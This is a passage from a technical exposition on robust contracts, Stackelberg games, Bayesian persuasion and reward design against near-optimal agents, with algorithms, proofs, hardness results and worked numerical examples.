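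c_a + u^A(p, a*) − δ ≥ F_a · r − u^P(p, a^δ)

Moving c_a to the right and u^P(p, a^δ) to the left turns this into

F_a · r − c_a ≤ u^A(p, a*) + u^P(p, a^δ) − δ

The left-hand side is the welfare of action a, which no contract can change. The right-hand side depends on the contract and the guess but not on a, so it is a single threshold, T(p), for all actions. Actions with welfare below T(p) must meet the exclusion condition, and those with welfare above it must meet the harmlessness condition. Bacchiocchi and colleagues swap these two cases in Lemma 4.2 and constraints (6b) and (6c) (Lemma 2 in the conference version), which would leave every program without a solution, but they state them correctly in the remark after the lemma.

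The rule works because each action's welfare is a fixed sum that the principal and the agent divide. Suppose an action's welfare is below the threshold. If the principal gets at least as much from it as from a^δ, the agent's utility is at least δ below u^A(p, a*), so the action is outside the agent's tolerance and is excluded as well as harmless. Now suppose the action's welfare is above the threshold. If the agent gets so little from it that the contract excludes it, the principal gets the rest, which is at least as much as it gets from a^δ, so the action is also harmless.

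### The algorithm

The principal cannot tell in advance which actions lie below T(p), because the threshold depends on the contract being computed. But the principal can rank the actions by welfare before choosing any payments, giving levels w_1 ≤ w_2 ≤ … ≤ w_n. The threshold must lie below all of these levels, between two neighbours, or above all of them, so there are only n + 1 cases. In each case, the principal knows which condition applies to which action.

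For a given guess and a given j between 1 and n + 1, the program is

maximise u^P(p, a^δ)

subject to

w_{j−1} ≤ T(p) ≤ w_j

F_a · p ≤ c_a + u^A(p, a*) − δ for the j − 1 actions with the lowest welfare

F_a · p ≤ F_a · r − u^P(p, a^δ) for all the other actions

p ≥ 0

At the two ends, w_0 is minus infinity and w_{n+1} is plus infinity. Since the utilities are linear in the payments, T(p) is too, and this is an ordinary linear program. The whole procedure is then:

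1. Rank the actions by welfare.
2. For every pair (a*, a^δ) and every j, solve the program above.
3. For each contract this produces, list the actual δ-best responses and record the principal's utility from the worst of them, which is the contract's score.
4. Return the contract with the highest score.

There are n² pairs and n + 1 programs for each pair, so there are n²(n + 1) programs. With 60 actions that is 219,600, which is manageable. The bound is polynomial in the number of actions, so it doesn't help when that number is itself exponentially large. *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) studies problems of this kind, in which agents can combine tasks freely.

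### Proof that the result is optimal

The proof has two halves. One shows that the programs miss nothing, and the other that they never promise more than a contract delivers.

For any contract p, suppose the principal correctly guesses the agent's best response a* and the δ-best response a^δ that is worst for the principal. Any action that is not a δ-best response has a shortfall of at least δ, so it meets the exclusion condition. Any δ-best response is at least as good for the principal as a^δ, so it meets the harmlessness condition. The contract p therefore satisfies the either-or constraint for every action. Its threshold falls in one of the n + 1 intervals, and the program for that interval has a value of at least u^P(p, a^δ), which is the score of p.

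For the other half, take any guess at all, however bad, and any contract p that satisfies the constraints of one of its programs. Let a be a true δ-best response to p. Then

u^A(p, a) > max over a′ of u^A(p, a′) − δ ≥ u^A(p, a*) − δ

so a fails the exclusion condition. It must therefore meet the harmlessness condition, u^P(p, a) ≥ u^P(p, a^δ). Because this holds for every δ-best response, including the worst, the score of p is at least as high as the value the program assigns to it.

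Now take the program with the highest value. No contract scores above that value (by the first half), and the contract this program produces scores at least that much (by the second half), so it is an optimal robust contract.

The programs don't require a* to be the agent's best response, although the exact method does. If a* is not the best response, u^A(p, a*) is lower than the agent's best available utility, so the exclusion condition requires a larger shortfall than necessary. A wrong guess can therefore make the principal too cautious, but the guarantee still holds.

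The definition of a δ-best response uses a strict inequality, so excluding an action takes a weak inequality, which a linear program can impose. Every feasible program has an optimal solution because its value cannot exceed 1. The argument therefore proves that an optimal robust contract exists and also gives a way to compute it.

### The algorithm on the three-action example

Take δ = 0.02 again. The welfare ranking is idling at 0, medium effort at 0.4 and high effort at 0.6.

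Suppose the principal guesses that high effort is both the agent's best response and the worst tolerated one. The threshold is then the welfare of high effort minus δ, or 0.58, whatever the payment. Idling and medium effort lie below it, so the contract must exclude both. This requires α to be at least 0.356 for idling and at least 0.55 for medium effort, so the principal sets α to 0.55 and gets 0.405. The other three programs for this guess have no solution, because the threshold is always between 0.4 and 0.6.

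If the guess is medium effort in both roles, the threshold is 0.38. Now only idling falls below the threshold, and excluding idling requires α = 0.24, which gives the principal 0.38. High effort need not be excluded, because it would give the principal 0.684.

When the two guessed actions differ, the threshold depends on the payment. With high effort as a* and medium effort as a^δ, it is 0.18 + 0.4α. When α is at most 0.55, the threshold is at most 0.4 and the contract has to exclude only idling. The best payment in this range is 0.356, with a value of 0.322. Above 0.55, the contract must also exclude medium effort, and the program for that interval returns α = 0.55 with a value of 0.225, the principal's utility from medium effort. That value is too low, because medium effort is not a δ-best response at α = 0.55. The algorithm records the contract's true score, 0.405, in its third step.

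The remaining six guesses have a value of zero, so the best robust contract is α = 0.55, as before. With three actions, there are 3² × 4 = 36 programs to solve.

The winning guess names the same action twice at δ = 0.02, but the two actions can differ at larger tolerances. At δ = 0.2, the best contract pays 0.556, which makes high effort the agent's best response and medium effort the worst tolerated one, and guarantees the principal 0.222. Guessing medium effort for both roles guarantees only 0.2, because the program then measures how far idling falls short of medium effort rather than high effort, and so sets a higher payment than necessary.

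The algorithm also works with more than two outcomes. In the case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the agent can idle, pay a cost of 1 for an equal chance of each of the two better outcomes, or pay a cost of 2 to raise the chance of the best outcome to five in six. These actions have welfare 0, 3 and 4. A tolerance of 2% of the top reward is 0.14. With the most costly action in both roles, the threshold is 3.86, and the contract must exclude the other two actions. The cheapest contract that does so pays 3.42 for the top outcome and nothing for the others, which leaves the principal with 3.15. No other guess gives the principal more, and the sharing recipe leaves it with about 3.0.

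### Doing it with fewer programs

The count of n²(n + 1) is enough to prove polynomial time, but the problem can be solved with far fewer programs.

The principal needs to guess only a*, not a^δ. It can replace u^P(p, a^δ) with a new unknown v, a utility that the contract must guarantee, and maximise v. An action is then harmless if it gives the principal at least v. Both halves of the proof still work with this substitution.

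About half of the remaining programs cannot have a solution. The action a* can never meet the exclusion condition, because it would have to fall short of itself by δ. So a* and every action ranked above it must be among the harmless actions. If a* has the k-th lowest welfare, that leaves k ways to divide the ranking.

The principal can also drop the constraint on T(p). The guarantee still holds because every action must still meet one of the two conditions. The threshold is needed only to show that the only divisions worth trying are those that exclude the low-welfare actions and keep the high-welfare ones harmless.

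With these changes, n(n + 1)/2 programs suffice, which is 1,830 for 60 actions and six for the three-action example. At δ = 0.02, the six are:

| Guessed best response | Actions to exclude | Best α | Guaranteed utility v |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Idle, medium | 0.55 | 0.405 |
| High | Idle | 0.356 | 0.322 |
| High | None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | Idle | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Medium | None | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | None | 0 | 0 |

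### Transfers and parallel hyperplanes

Written out in full, the threshold is

T(p) = (F_a* − F_a^δ) · p + F_a^δ · r − c_a* − δ

For each action a, the contracts at which T(p) equals action a's welfare form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two outcomes and a plane if there are three. The contract must exclude a on one side of the hyperplane, and a must be harmless on the other. The payments enter the equation only through (F_a* − F_a^δ) · p, which is the same for every a, so all n hyperplanes are parallel.

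Parallel hyperplanes create few regions. Sixty parallel lines divide a plane into 61 regions, whereas sixty lines at arbitrary angles can divide it into as many as 1,831. The gap widens with the number of outcomes, m. With arbitrary angles, the number of regions grows roughly like n^m for fixed m, which is polynomial in n, but it can reach 2^n when there are at least as many outcomes as actions. The algorithm therefore needs the hyperplanes to be parallel only when a problem has many actions and many outcomes.

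The two conditions are parallel because payments are transfers: F_a · p raises the agent's utility and lowers the principal's by the same amount. Both conditions therefore become limits on F_a · p, and comparing these limits cancels the payments and leaves only the welfare of a.

The exchange doesn't have to be one for one. If every unit the agent receives costs the principal κ units, perhaps because of a payroll tax, the principal can rank the actions by F_a · r − κc_a instead of by welfare, and the hyperplanes are still parallel. If the agent is risk-averse, however, its value for an uncertain payment is no longer proportional to the payment's average cost to the principal, so exclusion and harmlessness limit two different quantities.

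In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader's mixed strategy affects both players' utilities, but through two payoff tables that need not be related. Bacchiocchi and colleagues find it surprising that robust contracts are easier to compute than robust leader strategies, because payments can be arbitrarily large while mixed strategies form a simple bounded set.

The algorithm works for contracts because the principal can only pay. In a Stackelberg game with payments, the leader also chooses a move, so the hyperplanes need not be parallel. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the leader can play Top or Bottom and the follower can play Left, Middle or Right. If the leader plays Top, Middle has a total value of −3 to the two players and Right has −1. If the leader plays Bottom, Middle is worth 2 and Right is worth 1. Payments between the players do not change these totals, but the leader's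 move does, and the ranking of Middle and Right reverses when the leader plays Top more than a third of the time. The algorithm therefore has no fixed ranking to divide into n + 1 parts and doesn't carry over as it stands, though this doesn't prove that the robust version of such a game is hard.

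## In which related problems does allowing near-optimal responses make computation hard?

Ordinary Stackelberg games, in which the leader cannot pay the follower, are the problems most similar to the contract problem. If the follower best-responds exactly, both problems can be solved with one linear program per action. Allowing responses within δ of optimal makes the Stackelberg game computationally hard, but the contract problem remains easy.

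### Stackelberg games without payments

Suppose the follower has n actions and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The exact method of Gan and colleagues solves up to n² × 2^n linear programs, or about 100,000 when n = 10. They also showed that no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/(2n) of the leader's best utility, unless P = NP.

Their proof translates a known hard puzzle, exact 3-set cover, into a game. The puzzle gives 3k elements and a list of three-element sets, and asks whether some k of the sets contain every element exactly once. In the game, the leader picks a set S from the list, with probability x_S. The follower has three kinds of action:

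- A safe action always gives the follower 1, its highest possible utility, and gives the leader 1/k.
- For each set S, an action b_S is within the follower's tolerance only if x_S is above a tiny threshold λ. It gives the leader x_S.
- For each element i, an action c_i is within tolerance only if the sets containing i have a total probability noticeably below 1/k. It gives the leader nothing.

To rule out every c_i, the leader has to cover each element with probability about 1/k. But playing any set S with more than negligible probability brings b_S within tolerance, which limits the leader's score to at most x_S. The leader therefore wants to play each set with either high or negligible probability.

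With six elements, k = 2. If the list contains {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, the leader can play each with probability 1/2 and score 1/2. If the list is instead {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {1,5,6} and {2,4,6}, any two sets overlap, so no exact cover exists. To cover every element with probability 1/2, the leader must play each set with probability 1/4, and scores only about 1/4. In general, the leader scores 1/k if an exact cover exists and at most about 1/(2k) if it doesn't. A method that always came within 1/(2n) of the best score could distinguish these cases and so solve the puzzle.

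If the follower best-responded exactly and broke ties in the leader's favour, the same game would be trivial. The leader would play any one set S with certainty, b_S would tie with the safe action, and the leader would get 1. The puzzle affects the game only through the thresholds at which actions come within tolerance.

### Where the contract algorithm breaks down

The either-or constraint from the contract problem still applies to this game. Every follower action must be excluded (at least δ worse for the follower than its best response) or harmless (at least as good for the leader as the score v that the leader wants to guarantee). For b_S, the two conditions are

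exclusion: x_S ≤ λ

harmlessness: x_S ≥ v

With contracts, both conditions are upper limits on the same payment. Here one is an upper limit and the other is a lower limit, and the leader has to choose between them separately for each set, which gives more than a billion combinations for thirty sets.

The contract algorithm avoids this choice by ranking the actions by welfare. To see what happens to the ranking in a general game, write u_L and u_F for the leader's and follower's utilities, j* for the follower's best response and j^δ for the worst δ-best response. The comparison that produced the welfare threshold for contracts now says that the leader should require exclusion of action j when

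u_L(x, j) + u_F(x, j) ≤ u_F(x, j*) + u_L(x, j^δ) − δ

With contracts, the left-hand side is an action's fixed welfare, but without transfers it depends on the leader's mixed strategy x, in a different way for each j. The hyperplanes that separate the two cases are therefore no longer parallel and can divide the leader's strategies into exponentially many regions. The reduction from exact 3-set cover shows that no method of searching these regions takes polynomial time in every game, unless P = NP.

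### Approximation in quasi-polynomial time

Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the best score in quasi-polynomial time. The exponent in the running time grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so the running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

The algorithm tries every mixed strategy for the leader whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/K, where K is about log(2n)/(2ε²). There are at most about m^K of these. The algorithm relies on the fact that, for any mixed strategy, at least one of these gives the leader a utility within ε of what that strategy gives against every follower action.

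A grid strategy may be a poor choice, because a small change in the leader's strategy can bring a harmful action within tolerance. The algorithm therefore searches the region around each grid strategy. The leader's utilities barely change within that region, so for any target score the algorithm can determine in advance which follower actions are harmful. It then solves a set of linear programs to check whether some strategy in the region puts all the harmful ones outside the tolerance. In effect, the grid determines which actions must be excluded and which are harmless, as the welfare ranking does for contracts.

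With 60 actions for each player and ε = 0.1, K is 240 and there are about 10^63 grid strategies, far more than the 2^60 (about 10^18) response sets in the exact method. The scheme is mainly of theoretical interest, as evidence that a fixed ε is probably easier to achieve than 1/(2n). Gan and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists for every fixed ε. A similar question about Nash equilibria took about ten years to settle.

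### The inducibility gap

The utility the leader loses by being robust also behaves differently in these games. Gan and colleagues bound this loss using the inducibility gap Δ, the largest number such that, for every follower action j, the leader has some strategy that makes j at least Δ better for the follower than every other action.

If δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ. To see this, let x* be the leader's best strategy against an exact follower, j* the follower's response to it, and OPT the leader's utility. Let y be a strategy under which j* beats every other action by at least Δ. The leader then plays the mixture

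x′ = (1 − δ/Δ)x* + (δ/Δ)y

Under x*, the follower's utility from j* is at least as high as from any other action. Under y, it is higher by at least Δ. Under the mixture, it is therefore higher by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, so j* is the only δ-best response. The leader's utility under y is nonnegative, so the leader gets at least (1 − δ/Δ)OPT from the mixture, which is at least OPT − δ/Δ.

The mixture is easy to compute and gives the leader a good robust strategy when Δ is much larger than δ. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns getting closer to the optimum than δ/Δ. Gan and colleagues conclude that the difficult games have a small Δ and a large δ.

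When δ exceeds Δ, the leader's best score can drop abruptly. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, each player picks one of five moves, and both get nothing unless the moves match. Setting the small parameter in their example to 0.01 gives these payoffs:

| Matching move | Leader's utility | Follower's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
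| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Here Δ is 0.01. When δ is at most 0.01, the leader plays move 1 and gets 1. Just above that, the follower may not match move 1, and the leader's best score falls to 0.8. It falls again when δ passes 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and ends at 0.2, so the leader loses four fifths of its utility if the follower ignores differences of 0.05.

Transfers would solve the problem in this game. At δ = 0.015, if the leader could pay the follower 0.005 for matching move 1, every other reply would be 0.015 worse for the follower, and the leader would keep 0.995. Bacchiocchi and colleagues point out that this is why the guarantee for contracts doesn't depend on Δ. In the three-action contract example, Δ is about 0.067, the limit set by medium effort, but the principal's best score does not jump at δ = 0.067.

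### Persuasion

A principal can also influence an agent by controlling what the agent knows. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for sending signals about the state of the world, and a receiver updates its beliefs and acts. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, illustrate this with a seller of apples, a third of which are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. If the seller reveals each apple's quality, it sells a third of them. If it says "probably good" for every good apple and for 49.9 per cent of the bad ones, the buyer still gains slightly on average by buying after that signal, and the seller sells almost two thirds.

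This rule fails if the buyer values a good apple at 0.98 instead of 1, because the buyer then never buys. As with contracts, the remedy is a small extra margin. If the buyer has a tolerance of 0.02, the seller must make buying better than not buying by at least 0.02, so 51 per cent of the apples it calls "probably good" must be good. The seller can then give that label to only 48 per cent of the bad apples, and its sales fall from nearly 66.7 to 65.4 per cent of all apples.

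With more states and actions, computing the right margins becomes hard. When the receiver best-responds exactly, the sender needs only one signal per action, recommending that action, and a linear program of polynomial size finds the best signaling rule. Yang and Zhang show that one signal per action may not be enough when the receiver has a tolerance. In their example, the receiver has two actions, each right in one of two equally likely states, and neither is right in a third, extremely rare state. Both parties get 1 if the action is right and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is 1, which rules out the wrong action only when the receiver is certain of the state. A sender with three signals can reveal the state and get almost 1. A sender with two signals has to pool the rare state with a common one. The receiver is then slightly unsure of the state after the pooled signal and may choose the wrong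 action, so the sender loses half its utility.

A robust signal may thus have to specify a set of tolerated actions, and the number of possible signals grows exponentially with the number of actions. Yang and Zhang give exact polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed number of actions or a fixed number of states, and a quasi-polynomial approximation scheme for the general case.

They also prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses a puzzle that asks whether half the numbers in a list add up to zero, when the whole list does. Each number becomes a state. Some receiver actions hurt the sender if a signal makes any one state too likely, and others hurt it if a state remains possible but is not likely enough. To get the highest score, every signal must leave exactly half the states possible and equally likely, and a final pair of actions checks that their numbers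 add up to zero. As in the set-cover game, tolerance turns a continuous choice of probabilities into a yes-or-no choice for each item. (Bacchiocchi and colleagues describe this result as hardness of approximation, but Yang and Zhang's theorem covers only exact computation.)

The worst case can involve a large loss as well as being hard to compute. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) gives an example in which a near-optimal receiver leaves the sender far worse off than an exactly optimal one, and a condition under which the sender can avoid nearly all of this loss.

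### Contract problems that are hard for other reasons

Some contract problems are hard even with payments. The polynomial-time algorithm for robust contracts assumes one agent whose actions, costs and outcome probabilities the principal can list. Without these assumptions, the problem is often hard even if agents best-respond exactly.

| Problem | Assumption about the agent | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
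| Contract with everything listed | Worst δ-best response | Polynomial time |
| Stackelberg game | Exact | Polynomial time |
| Stackelberg game | Worst δ-best response | NP-hard to within 1/(2n); quasi-polynomial for fixed ε |
| Persuasion | Exact | Polynomial time |
| Persuasion | Worst δ-best response | NP-hard exactly; quasi-polynomial for fixed ε |
| Contract, exponentially many outcomes | Exact, or optimistic with tiny δ | NP-hard to within any constant factor |
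| Contract, exponentially many outcomes | Optimistic with constant δ | Constant fraction of welfare in polynomial time |
| One contract for many hidden types | Exact | Intractable |
| Fixed share, freely combined tasks | Exact | Can need exponentially many queries; often easy to approximate |
| Contract with uncertain costs, least regret | Exact | APX-hard |
| Contract with unknown extra actions | Exact | One formula per known action |

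In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues consider a salesperson with m products, whose effort level determines each product's chance of selling. Any set of products might sell, so there are 2^m outcomes, each with its own payment. With thirty products, every linear program has over a billion unknowns.

With only a few effort levels, finding the best contract exactly is already NP-hard. But if the agent errs in the principal's favour, an algorithm with running time polynomial in m and 1/δ, where δ is the tolerance, finds a contract that earns the principal at least OPT. With many effort levels, getting within any constant factor of OPT is NP-hard, and guaranteeing more than 40 per cent of OPT is still NP-hard when δ is positive but at most about one in three million. For any fixed δ, however, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a fixed-share contract that earns a constant fraction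 of the highest possible welfare, whatever the number of products.

These results use the optimistic reading, but robust contracts are no easier here when δ is very small and is part of the input. A robust contract achieves at least its score against an exact maximiser too, and OPT(δ) is at least OPT − 2√δ. A fast algorithm for finding the best robust contract would therefore also find nearly optimal ordinary contracts, and finding those is NP-hard.

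An agent that can combine n tasks freely has 2^n actions. Deng and colleagues study contracts that pay such an agent a fixed share of the reward. They cite an earlier proof that finding the exact best share can take exponentially many queries about the agent's responses. This holds even when the tasks' rewards simply add up, if each task costs the agent more when it does others as well. But they get within a fraction ε of the optimum using a number of queries roughly proportional to n log n/ε. A higher share never lowers the reward that an exact maximiser produces, so the principal can slightly overpay without knowing exactly where the agent switches tasks.

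They also allow the responses to these queries to fall short by up to τ, and guarantee the principal (1 − ε)OPT − 3τ/ε. If rewards are at most 1, setting ε = √(3τ) limits the loss to 2√(3τ), or about 0.11 at τ = 0.001. This bound grows with the square root of τ, as the contract bound does. But the guarantee applies only to the responses that the algorithm observes. An agent that later chose a different near-optimal set of tasks could leave the principal with less, so the contract isn't robust in the worst case.

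With more than one agent, a contract may have many equilibria and can work well in one but badly in another. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for settings where rewards have diminishing returns to further effort. The resulting contracts guarantee a constant fraction of the principal's best achievable utility in every coarse correlated equilibrium, a broad class of stable joint behaviour. The principal doesn't know which equilibrium the agents will reach, but no agent can gain by deviating from it. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, come closer to δ-best responses. They study a leader who faces the worst near-equilibrium among several followers in continuous time, in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. They give a partly heuristic description of the leader's value and leave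 a full solution open.

The principal may not know the agent's type, only a probability distribution over types, each with its own costs and outcome probabilities. Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite two earlier proofs that finding the best single contract is then intractable. The obvious method is to check every combination of responses, one per type, but ten types with ten actions each give ten billion combinations. The principal can, however, efficiently compute the best menu of randomised contracts, from which the agent picks one lottery over payment schedules, according to an earlier result reported in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024).

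Bernasconi and colleagues also study a principal that knows which costs are possible but not how likely each one is. The principal wants to minimise its regret, which is the most it could lose by not knowing the true costs. They prove that this problem is APX-hard, so polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee regret within an arbitrarily small percentage of the minimum unless P = NP.

They avoid this problem by replacing the set of costs with a finite list, such that every possible cost vector is within e of one on the list. The principal computes the best contract for the list and then gives the agent a fraction √(2e) of what the principal would have kept. This is the sharing step with a tolerance of 2e, as for the seller that misjudges its buyers. The regret is then at most 2√(2e) above the minimum. The method is efficient if a short list is enough and the principal can solve the problem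 for that list.

A principal that cares about its guaranteed utility rather than its regret may have an easier option. If it knows each cost to within e, it can compute the best robust contract for its estimated costs in polynomial time, with δ set slightly above 2e. The agent's true best response is then a δ-best response under the estimates, so the guarantee holds under the true costs. The hardness thus comes from the regret objective and the arbitrary shape of the cost set, not simply from uncertainty about costs.

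### Unknown actions

In Carroll's 2015 model, the agent may have actions that the principal doesn't know about. The principal can know much less than in any of these models, yet the optimal contract, a fixed share α of the reward, is the easiest to compute. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states that, beyond the standard assumptions of the hidden-action model, Carroll's theorem requires only that at least one known action has positive welfare.

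A fixed share works because the agent can only earn more by taking an unknown action if that action also produces a high enough reward. Suppose a known action has expected reward R and cost c. The agent can always get αR − c from it, so whatever action it chooses must pay it at least that much. Since costs are not negative, the expected reward of the chosen action is at least R − c/α, and the principal gets at least

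(1 − α)(R − c/α)

This is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². The principal computes this maximum for each known action and uses the share α for the action where it is largest, without solving a linear program.

In the three-action example, medium effort gives a guarantee of 0.153 and high effort 0.161, so the principal pays a share of about 0.577. The worst case is an unlisted action that costs the agent nothing and succeeds about 38 per cent of the time. The guarantee is far below the 0.405 that the principal can secure against a tolerance of 0.02, because the agent may take actions the principal doesn't know about.

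Linear contracts also do well under other kinds of uncertainty. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Zuo (2026) proves that when the principal has only partial knowledge of how likely each result is, for every contract there is a linear one with at least as good a worst case. But a principal that knows the agent's actions and their outcome probabilities can lose much of its potential earnings by using a linear contract. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues describe problems with n actions in which paying the agent the best fixed share earns the principal only about 1/n of what the best contract earns.

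## What happens when the agent acts over many steps?

A trained system usually makes a series of choices, and each choice affects what it can do next. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, plus the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In an MDP, the agent's best response is its optimal policy (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

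The principal could in theory reduce this to a one-step contract problem by treating every policy as a single action and every possible course of events as an outcome, and then run the algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues. But the algorithm requires a list of all the policies, and an agent with three actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies (those that fix one action per state). A practical method has to work with the states and actions directly.

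### Discouraging forbidden actions

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies the closest counterpart in reward design to robust contracts. A designer modifies an original reward function R₀ and gives the agent the new one, R. The designer forbids certain actions in certain states, perhaps because they lead to the edge of a cliff. The goal is to change the rewards as little as possible while ensuring that even an agent that is only nearly optimal avoids those actions.

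A policy's score is its average reward per step, with later rewards counting for less:

ρ(π, R) = sum over states s of μ^π(s) · R(s, π(s))

Here μ^π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, discounted in the same way. A policy is ε-optimal if its score is less than ε below the best score, so ε plays the part of the tolerance δ in the contract problem. A policy is acceptable if it takes no forbidden action in any state it can reach. The designer's problem is

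minimise over R: max over ε-optimal π of ( ‖R − R₀‖ − λ · ρ(π, R₀) )

subject to: every policy that is ε-optimal under R is acceptable

The penalty ‖R − R₀‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the reward table. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the designer cares about performance on the original task. As with a robust contract, the designer plans for the worst ε-optimal policy. An optimum exists whenever there is an acceptable policy.

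The designer has an easier job than a principal in two ways. It can reward actions directly, so hidden actions are not a problem, and it can lower rewards as well as raise them. Unlike a principal's cost, the designer's depends on how much the reward table changes, not on how often the agent collects the rewards.

### When actions have no later effects

Suppose there is only one state, in which the forbidden action earns 1 and the allowed action earns 0.6, and let the agent's tolerance ε be 0.1. The allowed action must earn at least 0.1 more than the forbidden one, but it starts 0.4 lower, so the designer must shift the difference by 0.5. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when both rewards move by the same amount, so the designer lowers the forbidden action's reward to 0.75 and raises the allowed action's to 0.85. The distance between the original and modified rewards is √(0.25²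 + 0.25²), or about 0.354. For an agent with almost no tolerance, it would be about 0.283.

The same approach works with many states if every action in a state leads to the same future. The designer can then treat each state separately. Banihashem and colleagues show that it should pick the allowed action a* with the highest original reward, set that action's reward to x + ε/μ(s), and lower every other reward above x to x. The level x solves

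sum over a ≠ a* of max(0, R₀(s, a) − x) = x + ε/μ(s) − R₀(s, a*)

so the total amount taken from the other actions equals the amount added to a*. The trade-off λ does not appear because the allowed action that earns the most on the original task is also the cheapest to promote.

The required margin is ε/μ(s) because a mistake in a rarely visited state barely lowers the agent's average reward. If the agent spends a tenth of its time in the state above, the margin must be 1 instead of 0.1. The new rewards are 0.3 and 1.3, and the cost is about 0.99, nearly three times as much. A designer who wants to prevent rare but serious mistakes therefore has to change rewards most in the states the agent seldom visits.

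### Why the general problem is hard

If actions do affect later states, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the designer cannot even approximate the minimum cost in polynomial time, unless P = NP. For any constant p between 0 and 1 (a plain number here, not a contract), it is NP-hard to tell whether the minimum is at most some value ξ or more than

ξ · √((|S||A|)^(1−p))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and p = 0.1, this factor is about 63. The theorem holds for λ = 0, so it doesn't depend on weighing cost against performance.

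The problem is hard because the designer is indifferent between acceptable policies. Suppose the designer requires one particular acceptable policy to outscore every unacceptable one by at least ε. Scores are linear in the rewards, so these constraints are linear and the reward functions that satisfy them form a convex set. But any acceptable policy will do, so the full set of solutions is a union of such sets, one for each acceptable policy. With two allowed actions in each of 30 states, the union contains more than a billion sets. The constraint in the one-step contract problem had the same either-or form, but the ranking by welfare made it manageable.

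The problem is hard because one reward can influence choices in several earlier states. The number of policies alone does not explain the hardness, because there are just as many when actions have no later effects. The proof uses exact 3-set cover, the puzzle behind the hardness of robust Stackelberg games. Each element becomes a state with one forbidden action and several allowed ones, and each allowed action leads to the state of a set that contains the element. Raising the reward in a set's state by 1 makes the action leading there good enough in the states of all three of its elements. One further state has a forbidden action that leads to a randomly chosen set, and this action becomes too attractive if the designer raises the sets' rewards by more than about k in total. If some k sets cover all 3k elements, the designer can raise only those sets' rewards, a change of size √k. If no such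 sets exist, the designer has to change rewards in other states, and the construction contains so many copies of those states that the change is far larger.

Unlike in Stackelberg games, the agent's tolerance does not cause the difficulty. The theorem holds for any positive ε, however small. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also cites an earlier proof by Ben-Porat and colleagues that a related problem, in which the designer has a limited budget for extra rewards, is NP-hard even if the agent maximises exactly.

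### Forcing one target policy

The problem becomes much easier if the designer names the policy it wants. Banihashem and colleagues note that earlier work had made this version of the problem tractable for MDPs in which every policy visits every state. For other MDPs, they give an efficient approximation method.

The approximation compares actions by their long-run values, which include the rewards the agent can expect later. In each state that the target policy visits, the target action's value must exceed that of every alternative by at least ε divided by the smallest share of time that a policy that differs from the target only in this action might spend in the state. This gives at most one linear constraint per state and alternative action, plus the equations that define the long-run values, so standard software can find the smallest change to the rewards.

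These constraints only rule out policies that deviate from the target in a single state, but that is enough to rule out policies that deviate in several. Suppose a policy deviates in several states. Because the target policy is optimal under the new rewards, the agent can undo at least one deviation without lowering its score. Repeating this leads to a policy with only one deviation, which scores at least ε below the target, so the original policy does too.

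The resulting reward function always enforces the target policy. Its cost exceeds the minimum by at most the square root of the sum of the squared margins. This bound is small if the agent visits every relevant state often and large if it rarely visits some of them.

### A surrogate problem and a local search

Since forcing one policy is tractable, a designer could choose an acceptable policy and force that. Banihashem and colleagues call the problem of choosing the policy and the rewards together a surrogate for the original one. Its solution always satisfies the original constraints, and its objective is at most

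(ε/μ_min) · √(|S||A|)

above the true optimum, where μ_min is the smallest positive share of time that any deterministic policy spends in any state.

The surrogate can be too cautious, because it separates the chosen policy from harmless alternatives as well as from forbidden ones. Suppose a single state has two allowed actions that both earn 0.6 and a forbidden action that earns 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the designer doesn't need to change any rewards, but the surrogate still moves those of the two allowed actions to 0.65 and 0.55, at a cost of 0.071. The bound permits 0.173 here, which is reasonably informative. In an MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions, where the agent spends 0.1 per cent of its time in the least-visited state, the bound permits 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

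Choosing which policy to force is still NP-hard to approximate within the same factor as the original problem, so Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the acceptable policy with the highest original score and estimates the cost of forcing it. It then goes through the states that this policy visits, beginning with those where the policy's action is furthest behind the best one in long-run value. In each state, it forbids the current action, finds the best remaining acceptable policy and estimates the cost of forcing that one. The search moves to the new policy only if the objective improves, so the result is never worse than the starting point. It stops when no such change helps.

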